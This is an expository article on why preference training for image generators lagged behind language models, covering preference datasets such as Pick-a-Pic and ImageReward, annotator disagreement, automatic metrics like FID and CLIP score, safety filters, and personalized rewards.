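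Human raters also preferred DALL·E 3, most strongly for its faithfulness to the prompt. Betker and colleagues report the ratings as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, DALL·E 3's lead over Midjourney 5.2 corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons on faithfulness, 56% on style and 53% on whether objects and bodies looked coherent. This is roughly what we would expect if better captions mainly improved faithfulness. However, Betker and colleagues say that DALL·E 3 had many other improvements over its predecessor and that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

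Recaptioning can only pass on what the captioner gets right. Betker and colleagues found DALL·E 3 unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath", which they attributed to their captioner's unreliable descriptions of position. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL·E 3 was poor at drawing particular species. Even perfect captions may not be enough, since the small models that Jeong and colleagues trained on correct labels sometimes miscounted. A caption describes an existing picture but doesn't show which of the model's attempts at it would be wrong.

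Long Ouyang, the lead author of the InstructGPT paper, is also an author of the DALL·E 3 paper. If OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 without a preference stage, ignorance of the method is therefore a poor explanation. But OpenAI deliberately left most details of the training out of the paper, so we can't tell from it whether preferences played some part.

### Picking the best of many pictures

Re-ranking means generating several images for a prompt, scoring each one, and keeping the highest-scoring image. It automates what users did when they chose from a grid of four. Kirstain and colleagues tested it with PickScore, a reward model they had trained on users' choices. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 100 images by combining five starting noises with 20 versions of the prompt, some of which added flattering phrases such as "award-winning".

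Raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to a random image made from the plain prompt in 71.4% of comparisons, and to a random image from all 20 versions of the prompt in 82.0%. The difference suggests that the added phrases made the average image worse, and that most of the benefit came from choosing well among varied candidates.

The benefit depends heavily on which score is used. When Kirstain and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor to choose from the same 100 images, the chosen image lost to the one with the highest PickScore 85.1% of the time. A randomly chosen image lost 82.0% of the time, so selecting by aesthetic score seems to have been no better than selecting at random.

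Re-ranking with a score like PickScore is the closest substitute for a preference stage. The score is based on people's judgements of generated pictures, and it can penalize faults that only generators make. If 1% of a model's pictures for a prompt are excellent and the score identifies them reliably, the highest-scoring of 100 is excellent 63% of the time. But re-ranking doesn't change the model, so the next prompt requires another 100 pictures, while a preference stage does most of the computation once, during training.

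PickScore appeared only in 2023, too late for the first wave of image models. Before then, developers could rank images by CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. But when the two methods were compared, people preferred the image with the highest PickScore to the one with the highest CLIP score 71.3% of the time.

### Filters against harmful pictures

One purpose of the preference stage in language models was to prevent harmful output. Companies that offered image generators to the public needed another way to do this. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several safeguards. OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent images from the training data. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to DALL·E 3, could refuse a request or rewrite it, for example to take out the name of a public figure. Separate programs checked the prompt for forbidden content,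 and others checked the finished picture.

Each layer has weaknesses. The data filter removed sexual images, which disproportionately showed women, so strict filtering made the model less likely to draw women. OpenAI relaxed its broad filters in favour of narrower ones. Prompt filters miss what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. Rewriting a prompt can change what the user meant, and early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

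A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded, but it requires a reliable classifier. OpenAI first labelled generated pictures by whether their prompts looked unsafe, but some labels were wrong because an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. It then cleaned the labels and added artificial examples in which a sexual image filled a small part of a harmless one. On a set of 64 difficult pictures, the improved classifier caught 50, while the original caught 1.

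An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced sexualized pictures from harmless prompts, such as one describing a person enjoying a picnic in a park. A prompt filter could not reasonably block such prompts, so when a classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer denoising away from sexualized images. On prompts OpenAI chose to provoke the problem, the launch version produced sexualized or borderline pictures 0.7% of the time.

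This steering reverses the sign of guidance. It lowers the weight of an image as the classifier's probability of sexual content rises, so it acts as a learned penalty on the model's own outputs. But it applies only during sampling and only to the fault the classifier detects. Penalizing bad anatomy or dull composition in the same way would require a classifier for each.

Filters outside the model suit a company that runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI again relied on its existing safety infrastructure when it released a new image generator in GPT-4o, according to the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Filters offer much less protection for openly released models such as Stable Diffusion, because anyone who runs the weights can leave the filters out.

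## Why was preference data for images hard to collect?

Preference data for images was scarce before 2023 mainly because few people had tried to collect it publicly. Judgements of pictures are somewhat noisier than judgements of text, and collecting them raises problems with explicit content and consent. But once research groups tried, they released four datasets between March and June 2023, one with about three times as many rankings as the data used for InstructGPT.

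Kirstain and colleagues argued in Pick-a-Pic, published in May 2023, that image researchers had paid little attention to modelling users' preferences largely because there was no large, open dataset of preferences over pictures from the best generators of the time. Usually only companies could collect such data, and the public had no access to it. However, the lack of attention could also explain the lack of data, since a dataset may be missing either because it is hard to make or because nobody has wanted it enough to try.

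### Paid annotators and volunteers

Xu and colleagues paid trained annotators to build the ImageReward dataset. They took 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and pictures, with four to nine pictures for each prompt. An annotator first categorized the prompt and flagged any problems with it. They then rated each picture from 1 to 7 for faithfulness to the prompt, for realism and freedom from errors, and overall, so a prompt with eight pictures required 24 ratings. They also ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, and finally ranked the pictures.

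Two months of annotation produced valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yield 136,892 preference pairs. Designing the procedure took further months. The annotators followed written rules for cases where one picture was more faithful to the prompt and another more realistic. In most cases realism and harmlessness came first, but a clearly more faithful picture could rank higher if it was only slightly worse in other respects. The rankings therefore partly reflect the researchers' view of what matters in a picture.

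Kirstain and colleagues collected preferences from volunteers through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. The researchers advertised the app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users, or about 150 per user. Their experiments used an earlier, filtered version of the data with 583,747 training examples. To keep out careless or dishonest judgements, they required users to log in, limited how many choices each could make, and banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once.

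Wu, Sun and colleagues collected preferences without recruiting anyone, by downloading the chat history of the Discord channel that hosted the Stable Diffusion bot. A user who liked one of the bot's pictures could send it back and receive refined versions, and the researchers treated this as a preference for that picture over the others. This is called implicit feedback, because the preference is a by-product of the user trying to get a better picture. Such data is cheap to collect but harder to interpret than explicit feedback, since a user might send back the picture that seems easiest to improve rather than the best one.

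This collection is the first version of the Human Preference Dataset, or HPD v1. HPD v2 has the same lead researcher but used a different method. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023, *Human Preference Score v2*) hired 57 people to rank pictures from several generators, along with some real photographs.

| Dataset | Collected by | Who judged | What they did | Choices or pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | Wu, Sun and colleagues | Discord users | Picked one of two to four pictures to refine | 25,205 |
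| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators | Ranked four to nine pictures | 136,892 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Kirstain and colleagues | Users of a web app | Chose between two pictures or declared a tie | 968,965 |
| HPD v2 | Wu, Hao and colleagues | Hired annotators | Ranked four pictures (nine or ten in the test set) | 798,090 |

The last column makes the datasets look more different in size than they are. Ranking four pictures takes one person a single sitting but yields six pairs. HPD v2's training set has 107,515 rankings of this kind, and its test set has another 4,000 longer ones, so about 111,500 rankings lie behind the 798,090 choices. (The paper's abstract describes them as choices on 433,760 pairs of images, but that is the number of individual images.)

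Many of the judgements in Pick-a-Pic concern the same few prompts. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 34.9% of its examples used prompts that occurred more than 50 times, although these were only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues compensated by giving less weight to examples with common prompts when they trained PickScore. That training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors, so collecting the labels was a much bigger obstacle than the computation.

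### How much people disagree

Xu and colleagues rejected applicants whose judgements differed too much from those of the researchers and the other annotators. The annotators they hired still agreed with one another on which picture was better only 65.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from 778 pairs of pictures for 40 prompts.

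A simple model gives a sense of how noisy such labels are. Suppose that one picture in each pair is more widely preferred, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$A=q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

For $A=0.653$, $q$ is about 0.78, so 22% of labels would go against the common preference. A majority vote of three annotators would reduce this to 13% but triple the cost. Xu and colleagues had one annotator judge each prompt and an inspector check the work, and they acknowledged that using several annotators might have given more consistent labels.

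Some disagreements between annotators are differences in taste, but the model treats every disagreement as an error. If one person likes saturated fantasy art and another likes plain photographs, both labels are correct for the person who gave them, and adding annotators won't remove the conflict. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) criticizes both versions of HPD for focusing on overall preference without considering that people's tastes differ.

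Agreement also depends heavily on which pictures people compare. Ten annotators judged every group of pictures in HPD v2's test set, so Wu, Hao and colleagues could calculate agreement for each pair of generators. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Agreement averages 65% across the six pairings of the four generators that supplied the training set's synthetic pictures, almost the same as in ImageReward.

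People often disagree about which image is better when two generators are about equally good, though they mostly agree when one is clearly better. A preference stage usually needs comparisons between outputs of a single model. Those outputs are likely to be similar in quality, so the most relevant labels are also likely to be among the noisiest.

Users' choices are hard for other people to predict. Kirstain and colleagues asked annotators to guess which pictures users had chosen in Pick-a-Pic's test set. With partial credit for ties, the annotators scored 68.0%, about a quarter of the way from random guessing (56.8%) to perfect prediction.

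Kirstain and colleagues point out that the annotators didn't know what the user had in mind. One prompt in the dataset is "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear". Someone who wanted it for a child's birthday card might reject the fiercest bear, even if it was the best drawing, and an annotator would have no way of knowing why. But the annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers, so professionals might have done better. PickScore reached 70.5% on the same test, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman, but its 2.5-point lead over the annotators on 500 examples could be due to chance.

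The prompts cause some of the confusion. About 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB mention "artstation", a website for artists, and some ask for incompatible things, such as a Renaissance oil painting that is also hyperrealistic. An annotator can't say how well a picture fits a contradictory prompt. Wu, Hao and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences before they generated the pictures. This made the task clearer but moved the data away from what users had asked for. For example, one user wanted a portrait of the actor Robert Redford as the Star Wars character Jacen Solo, but the rewritten prompt leaves out Redford.

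Paid annotators and ordinary users may also judge images by different criteria. On Pick-a-Pic's test, a scorer trained on the 25,205 choices from Discord was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for one trained on ImageReward's 136,892 pairs. On ImageReward's own test, ImageReward's scorer did better, with 65.1% against 60.8% for the Discord one. The two scorers also differ in design, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. But the results are what we would expect if annotators following rules choose differently from users picking what they like, and they mean that data from one group is an imperfect substitute for data from the other.

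### Explicit content and consent

People use image generators to make pornographic and violent pictures, and the models sometimes produce them even when users don't ask for them. Anyone collecting preferences has to decide whether to show such pictures to annotators and whether to publish them. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts containing certain phrases, banned users who made explicit pictures, and filtered the results, but they warn that some explicit material remains. Wu, Sun and colleagues removed pictures that the Discord bot's detector flagged.

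Xu and colleagues let annotators skip a limited number of tasks that made them uncomfortable. Their instructions allowed nudity if the prompt called for a work of art, but not if the picture showed a real person. They addressed nudity because it is common in Western painting and sculpture but often considered inappropriate in China, where they worked. A team elsewhere might have chosen different rules, and its labels would then have favoured different pictures.

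Filtering makes a dataset easier to publish but removes examples that a preference stage could learn from. A model that sometimes produces a sexualized picture from a harmless prompt would benefit from pairs in which people rejected such a picture. If the collectors delete those pairs, the remaining data contains little information about the fault. ImageReward is less affected because its annotators recorded sexual and violent content and ranked harmful pictures lower.

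Consent is easier to obtain in a purpose-built app than from existing records. Every Pick-a-Pic user explicitly agreed to have their choices published, and the researchers anonymized their identities. The people on the Discord channel were asking a bot for pictures, not taking part in a study. Wu, Sun and colleagues left out pictures made from an uploaded image because the upload might contain private information. A company that wanted to release millions of logged choices would face the same issue on a larger scale, which may be one reason such data stayed private.

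### Pairs that age

Preference pairs become less useful as generators improve. *HPSv3* (2025) calls HPD v2's selection of models outdated because it ends with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its own dataset adds images from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. It also returns to implicit feedback, with 331,955 images made by Midjourney users on Discord and records of which ones those users preferred.

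Suppose an old generator drew two hands, one with six fingers and one with seven, and an annotator preferred the first. Training on this pair with DPO makes the six-fingered hand more likely relative to the seven-fingered one. That might help a model that makes similar mistakes, but it would do little for a newer model that usually draws five fingers.

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of preferred pictures in the second, larger release of Pick-a-Pic that still have visible defects or unnatural colours. The paper points out that a label only records which of two pictures is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair of poor pictures and a pair of excellent ones can therefore produce exactly the same training signal.

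They instead build pairs from real photographs. They take a professional photograph, find its most eye-catching region with a detection program, and have an old version of Stable Diffusion repaint that region. They treat the original as the winner and the damaged copy as the loser. They first train the image model to favour real photographs over its own outputs, then run DPO on only 512 of these pairs. They report results competitive with ordinary preference training on several automatic measures. No one compares the pictures in these pairs, so the method replaces human preferences with the assumption that a good photograph is better than a damaged one. That assumption is safe for defects, but it gives little guidance on which of two flawless pictures a user would prefer.

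Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, that a choice between two good pictures may reveal little and that a choice between two bad ones gives the model nothing good to imitate. Their method trains the model on examples of desirable pictures and uses the model's own current outputs as the contrast, so the negative examples stay up to date. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't learn from logs of users' clicks. The method's results scored higher on PickScore than those of earlier methods more than 70% of the time. But PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic's pairs, so the researchers still needed pairwise human choices to measure their success.

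Others keep the old pictures and replace the labels. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) relabelled Pick-a-Pic's pairs by a majority vote of automatic scorers. These labels are more consistent than those of thousands of different users, and anyone can produce them for new pictures at little cost. However, two of the scorers, PickScore and the Human Preference Score, were trained on human choices, so the method reuses earlier preference data along with any biases in it.

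More data may not help if the standard model of preferences, Bradley-Terry, is wrong. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, note that preferences can be cyclic, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen in a group even if each person is consistent. If three people rank the pictures A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry gives each picture a single score, so it can't represent such a cycle however many labels it is trained on. Hu and colleagues propose a different training objective, but they still train on Pick-a-Pic.

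*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, September 2026) also uses Pick-a-Pic, more than three years after the dataset first appeared. Newer human preference datasets exist, but some are small. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* uses an open collection from 2024 that has just over 7,000 pairs. Researchers continue to use Pick-a-Pic partly because a new method is easier to compare with older ones if it uses the same data. Its continued use also suggests that they still find the old pairs useful.

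### Were pictures harder to judge than text?

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for ImageReward's annotators. If each annotator independently matches the common preference with probability $q$, these rates imply that $q$ is about 84% for text and 78% for images. The number of labels needed to average out the noise is proportional to $1/(2q-1)^2$, so images would need about one and a half times as many labels for the same reliability, a meaningful but not prohibitive increase.

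Even this gap may depend more on which outputs were compared than on the difference between pictures and text. Across all 36 pairings of the nine generators in HPD v2's test set, average agreement is about 78%, higher than for InstructGPT. The figure is high because the set includes some very weak generators. We can't tell whether pictures are harder to judge than text without a study that matches the quality gaps in both media.

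The amount of data required wasn't prohibitive either. ImageReward covered about a quarter as many prompts as InstructGPT's 33,000, and HPD v2 covered more than three times as many. A useful scorer needed even less data. Xu and colleagues trained their scorer on different amounts of data, and it correctly predicted annotators' preferences 63.1% of the time with 1,000 prompts and 65.1% with about 8,000. The first 1,000 prompts, or roughly 15,000 pairs, therefore provided most of the improvement over chance.

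Kirstain and colleagues' explanation is partly right, because language researchers did have open data earlier. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons between chatbot responses that *UrbanAlign* (2026) lists at 170,000 pairs. Nothing comparable existed for images until the following spring, so academic researchers who wanted to copy the InstructGPT method had to wait about a year longer or collect their own data.

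Researchers did have some human ratings of generated pictures. In 2022, Stability AI published Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of almost 200,000 of them. The ratings measured only how attractive each picture was, and they didn't compare two pictures for the same prompt, so they were a poor basis for a general reward model. Wu, Hao and colleagues note that these ratings helped to train the aesthetic predictor, which builders used to select web images.

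The difficulty of collecting data is least convincing as an explanation for companies. A company whose image generator displays four pictures gets a preference whenever a user picks one, while a company whose chatbot gives one answer at a time has to ask for comparisons. OpenAI was showing users four images at a time by July 2022, and it already had people who had collected rankings for InstructGPT. Midjourney's users were making similar choices on Discord, some in channels where outsiders could later collect the results. Companies may have used these choices in ways they didn't publish. If they didn't use them, a shortage of data is unlikely to have been the reason.

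## Why is it hard to define a reward for an image?

A reward for images is hard to define because it has to combine faithfulness to the prompt, realism, beauty and harmlessness into one number, and people disagree about how much each matters. The automatic measures available in 2022 matched people's preferences poorly, though scores learned from people's choices do better. But developers of language models faced much the same problem and still trained on imperfect rewards.

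### Putting several qualities into one number

Researchers divide image quality in different ways. ImageReward separates faithfulness, realism and harmlessness. Its annotators flagged body faults most often, in 21% of the pictures. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, the MJ-Bench test compares pictures on faithfulness, safety, image quality and social bias. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson use a finer list in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, including aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition and whether the requested objects are present.

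These qualities can conflict. Suppose someone asks for a lighthouse, two sailing boats, a gull and a crescent moon. A plain picture shows all five objects in flat light, so it gets 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.5 for beauty. A handsome picture leaves out the gull and one of the boats, so it gets 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.8 for beauty. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum, with a weight $w$ on faithfulness:

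$$r = w\cdot\text{faithfulness}+(1-w)\cdot\text{beauty}.$$

With $w=0.5$, the plain picture scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. With $w=0.3$, the attractive one scores higher, 0.74 to 0.65. The ranking changes at $w=3/7$, or about 0.43, and the pictures and prompt don't determine whether $w$ should be above or below that value.

The scale of each score matters as much as its weight. If the beauty score runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the plain picture gets 5 and the handsome one gets 8. With $w=0.5$, the handsome picture now scores higher, 4.3 to 3.0, although only the scale has changed. Tamboli and colleagues give unknown weights and mismatched scales as reasons not to add up existing scores, and they point out that training to improve one score can make another worse.

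The right weight for each quality also depends on the prompt. Tamboli and colleagues use the example of a warning sign for a flooded street, where the sign must be legible and the flood obvious. A beautiful picture with a garbled sign would be useless as a warning but might be fine as an album cover.

Tamboli and colleagues' majority vote among scorers removes the problem of units, but counting every scorer equally is still a choice of weights. The vote also ignores the size of the differences, so three scorers that rate one picture slightly higher can outvote a fourth that rates it much lower because a sign is missing.

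Harmlessness fits a weighted sum especially badly, because most people would not accept a sexualized picture of a real person in exchange for better lighting. Scoring each quality separately would avoid the weighing and help diagnose what a model gets wrong, but a training method that makes one picture more likely than another requires an overall judgment of which is better.

### FID, CLIP score and aesthetic predictors

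Before 2023, image researchers mostly relied on three kinds of automatic measure, none of which was trained on people's choices between pictures.

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

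where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. If each image were a single number, this would reduce to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator that produced only typical, well-made pictures would then have the right mean but too little spread, and its FID would suffer even if every picture was good.

FID can't serve directly as a reward $r(c,x)$ because it scores a whole set of images and can't be used to rank two individual ones. It also doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. A generator that swapped cats and dogs, drawing an excellent picture of one whenever the prompt asked for the other, could have a perfect FID.

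CLIP score can be computed for a single picture. CLIP converts the prompt and the picture into vectors, and the score measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It is a poor measure of beauty or anatomy. It is probably also a poor measure of whether the picture has the right number of objects in the right places, because CLIP was trained on web captions, which rarely mention these details.

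An aesthetic predictor has the opposite weakness, since it scores the picture without the prompt.

To test FID and CLIP score, Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators themselves. For each of 100 prompts from real users, they picked the best of ten pictures from each generator, then ranked those pictures.

| Generator | Rank by people | Rank by CLIP score | Rank by FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 2 | 5 |
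| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

CLIP score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's judgements and FID had one of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Much of that agreement comes from CogView 2, which everyone placed last. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.30 and −0.60. Six generators are too few for precise conclusions, and the comparison puts FID at some disadvantage because Xu and colleagues computed it on photo captions from the COCO collection instead of the users' prompts.

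Kirstain and colleagues gave FID a fairer test by having people also judge pictures made from COCO captions. They ran three models at three guidance scales each and compared the nine resulting generators. FID's correlation with people's preferences was −0.900, so people tended to prefer the generators with worse FIDs. PickScore's correlation was 0.917.

FID's correlation with human preferences was strongly negative, though a measure that ignores the prompt might be expected to have a correlation near zero. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that guidance is responsible, since people prefer images made at higher guidance scales, but those scales worsen FID. The generators in their test differed mainly in guidance, so the result doesn't show that FID is this misleading in general. But a developer who tuned guidance by FID would probably have chosen a setting that users disliked.

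CLIP score and the aesthetic predictor also did poorly on individual pictures. On ImageReward's test, where random guessing would be right half the time, CLIP score picked the annotators' preferred picture 54.8% of the time and the aesthetic predictor 57.4%. The two combined did better than either alone, but still fell well below ImageReward's 65.1%. People's overall preferences therefore depend on something that these two measures leave out, however carefully they are weighted.

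### Scores learned from people's choices

A scorer trained on people's choices learns the weights implicitly, so nobody has to set them by hand. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model for text.

PickScore starts from a large version of CLIP and keeps its structure. One network turns the prompt $c$ into a vector, another turns the picture $x$ into a vector, and the score is their inner product multiplied by a learned constant $T$:

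$$s(c,x)=T\;E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x).$$

When a user declared a tie, training moves the predicted probability of preferring each picture towards 0.5. PickScore is much like a CLIP score, except that what counts as a good match is learned from users' choices as well as captions.

ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network trained on pictures and text. It combines the features of the picture with those of the prompt through cross-attention, and a small network turns the result into a score. This lets ImageReward relate parts of the picture to particular words, which may help with details, whereas PickScore summarizes the picture before it has any information about the prompt. When Xu and colleagues trained both networks on the same preference data, BLIP's accuracy was about two points higher than CLIP's. BLIP quickly overfitted the data, so they kept some of its layers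 fixed.

Neither scorer is trained on the reasons for a choice. If a user rejects a picture because of a sixth finger, the training data only records that the other picture won. The scorer has to infer from many such pairs that extra fingers are bad, and it may instead learn to favour something else the winning pictures had in common, such as stronger colours. *GenEval* (2023), which introduced a test of whether pictures show the requested objects, criticizes preference scores for combining aesthetics, realism and faithfulness into a single number. Its own method reports which errors each picture contains.

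Kirstain and colleagues examined pairs on which PickScore and the original CLIP disagreed. PickScore often chose the more attractive picture, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness. This is like setting $w$ low enough in the example above for the handsome picture with the missing boat to win. It is debatable whether this is a fault, because users may have made the same trade when they chose. But PickScore would be the wrong reward for a developer who mainly wanted better faithfulness.

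Even so, learned scorers were good enough to be useful. Xu and colleagues used three of them to pick the best of 64 pictures for prompts from real users, then had people compare each pick with an ordinary picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4. People preferred the picture chosen by the first Human Preference Score 67% of the time, the one chosen by PickScore 72% of the time, and the one chosen by ImageReward 73% of the time.

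Reward models are less consistent at ranking whole generators. Kirstain and colleagues compared 45 combinations of model and guidance scale using choices people made in their web app. The correlation with users' preferences was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.67 for the Human Preference Score, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. PickScore had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same app. But ImageReward had ranked generators perfectly in its makers' own test, and its drop here shows how much these results depend on who judges and which images they compare.

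### Rewards that a program can check

Some parts of a prompt can be checked objectively. If the prompt specifies three apples, an object detector can count the apples in the image. If it specifies a shop sign reading "BAKERY", a text-recognition program can read the sign and count the letter errors. "BAKRY" is missing one of six letters, so it might score 0.83. These rewards need no preference data, and people can agree on what they should measure.

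GenEval works this way, using an object detector. *TIFA* (2023) covers more of the prompt by having a language model turn it into questions with known answers, such as whether there is a gull in the picture. A second model that can process images answers the questions, and the picture's score depends on how many answers are right. The TIFA test set has 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. *TIFA* reports that the generators of the time handled common objects, animals and colours well but struggled to combine several objects and place them correctly.

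*EvalMuse-40K* (2024) splits each prompt into elements and then writes a yes-or-no question for each, which makes the questions easier to control and the score easier to explain.

The checkers make mistakes too. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples in which GenEval fails because of its detector, TIFA scores the meaning of a picture inaccurately, and EvalMuse has trouble with negation and counting. A prompt such as "a street with no cars" tests negation, because a checker that looks for the named objects may reward a picture for having cars. *DynEval* selected its examples to promote its own evaluator, so they show that the failures happen but not how often.

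A common precaution is to repeat the check with a second model. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on improving image generators, reports results on GenEval 2, in which a vision-language model (one that takes in pictures and text and responds in text) answers simple questions about each picture. The researchers had a different vision-language model answer the same questions, which made them more likely to catch a generator that had only learned to score well with the first model.

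Someone still has to decide how to combine the answers into one score. GenEval 2 reports both an arithmetic and a geometric mean. If a picture scores 0.9 on three questions and 0.1 on a fourth, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.52, because the geometric mean penalizes the picture more heavily for one missing element.

Checkable rewards also leave out much of what people want. A program can confirm that there are three apples, but three apples pasted onto a grey background would pass. Training on the count alone doesn't reward a model for making the picture attractive, so developers who also care about looks need another reward and must again decide how much weight to give each one.

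### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can also judge which of two pictures is better overall. This is attractive because a developer can describe what matters in ordinary words and change how much each criterion counts by changing the instructions.

The judges' accuracy varies widely with the kind of prompt. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) tested a range of models on pairs of generated images that people had compared. The best models agreed with people 73–74% of the time on prompts from OneIG-Bench. Agreement ranged from 48% to 78.5% across models on prompts from RealUnify, and from 47% to 66% on prompts from WISE, which require general knowledge. Human experts largely agreed on the pairs tested, so differences of taste are unlikely to explain most of the errors.

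*Calibrating MLLM as a judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) reports that multimodal LLM judges are often biased and overconfident, and that they judge some kinds of image better than others. Overconfidence matters for training because a confident wrong judgement can push a generator as strongly as a correct one. Weak judges are a risk to safety as well as image quality, since Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-Bench*, want to use judges' feedback to correct bias and unsafe output.

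These judges would have been of little help in 2022, when developers who wanted an overall score for images had to train a scoring model on human preferences.

### Whose taste should the reward represent?

Even a perfect measure of average preference would not show whether users disagree. Suppose half of a generator's users strongly prefer a saturated fantasy picture to a plain photograph, and the other half prefer the photograph just as strongly. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pictures the same score, as it would if no user cared which one they got.

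Training can make a model produce almost exclusively what a small majority of users prefer. Suppose 60% of users prefer the fantasy picture, so that its score is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the starting model produces each picture half the time, the RLHF formula with $\beta=0.1$ raises the share of fantasy pictures to 98%. The other 40% of users then almost never get the picture they prefer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model can't represent the variety of people's tastes, and suggest training several.

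Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, object to labels that record only a winner and a loser. They use PickScore to replace each label with a probability, so that a pair with nearly equal scores has little influence on training. Because these probabilities aren't based on measured disagreement, they can show that two pictures have similar average appeal, but not whether users are indifferent or sharply divided.

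To measure how much tastes differ, researchers need many people to judge the same pictures. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected 70,000 ratings of about 5,000 pictures from two recent generators, with about 15 people rating each picture. People saw one picture at a time and rated how good it looked, so the ratings measure beauty, not faithfulness to the prompt.

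The researchers then trained a model to predict each person's ratings from the picture, the prompt, details such as the person's age, and some of their earlier ratings. They tested how often different scorers could tell which of two pictures a new user had rated higher:

| Scorer | Accuracy for individual users |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 51.1% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% |
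| Personal model, given 15 of the user's ratings | 66.3% |

The aesthetic predictor performed close to chance even though the task was purely aesthetic. Personalization itself added little. HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user, was only two points behind the personalized model, even though it hadn't been trained on these ratings.

On pairs that divided people, a shared score can be right only about half the time, because it ranks the two images the same way for everyone. The personal model was right on 61.4% of these pairs for users whose ratings it had been trained on, and 55.2% for new users. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose to nearly 80% when the researchers left out pairs whose images a user had rated almost the same, so many of its errors were on pairs where the user had no clear preference.

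Maerten and colleagues also used the model to improve prompts for six users, then asked people to compare the resulting pictures. On the usual Elo scale, their results imply that a picture would beat the original 57% of the time if it was optimized for the person judging it, and 53% of the time if it was optimized for someone else. So nearly half of the gain over an even 50% came from making pictures that people liked in general.

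Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, report a larger benefit from personal rewards. They first compress about 500 visual attributes, such as art style and mood, into 50 dimensions, and train a network to score any picture on each of them. A user's reward is then a weighted sum,

$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u\cdot s(c,x),$$

where $s(c,x)$ is the list of 50 scores and $\lambda_u$ is that user's list of weights. The weights come from the user's past choices through the Bradley-Terry model. To cope with users who have made few choices, each person's weights consist of a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation that training keeps small.

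This method correctly predicted 77.1% of the choices it had not been trained on for 631 Pick-a-Pic users, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. Part of the gain may come from how Pick-a-Pic carries the winning picture over to the next comparison, so the same picture can appear in both the training and test choices unless researchers separate them. The method could also train on more than 60 choices from most of these users, while Maerten and colleagues' model had only 15 ratings from each new user.

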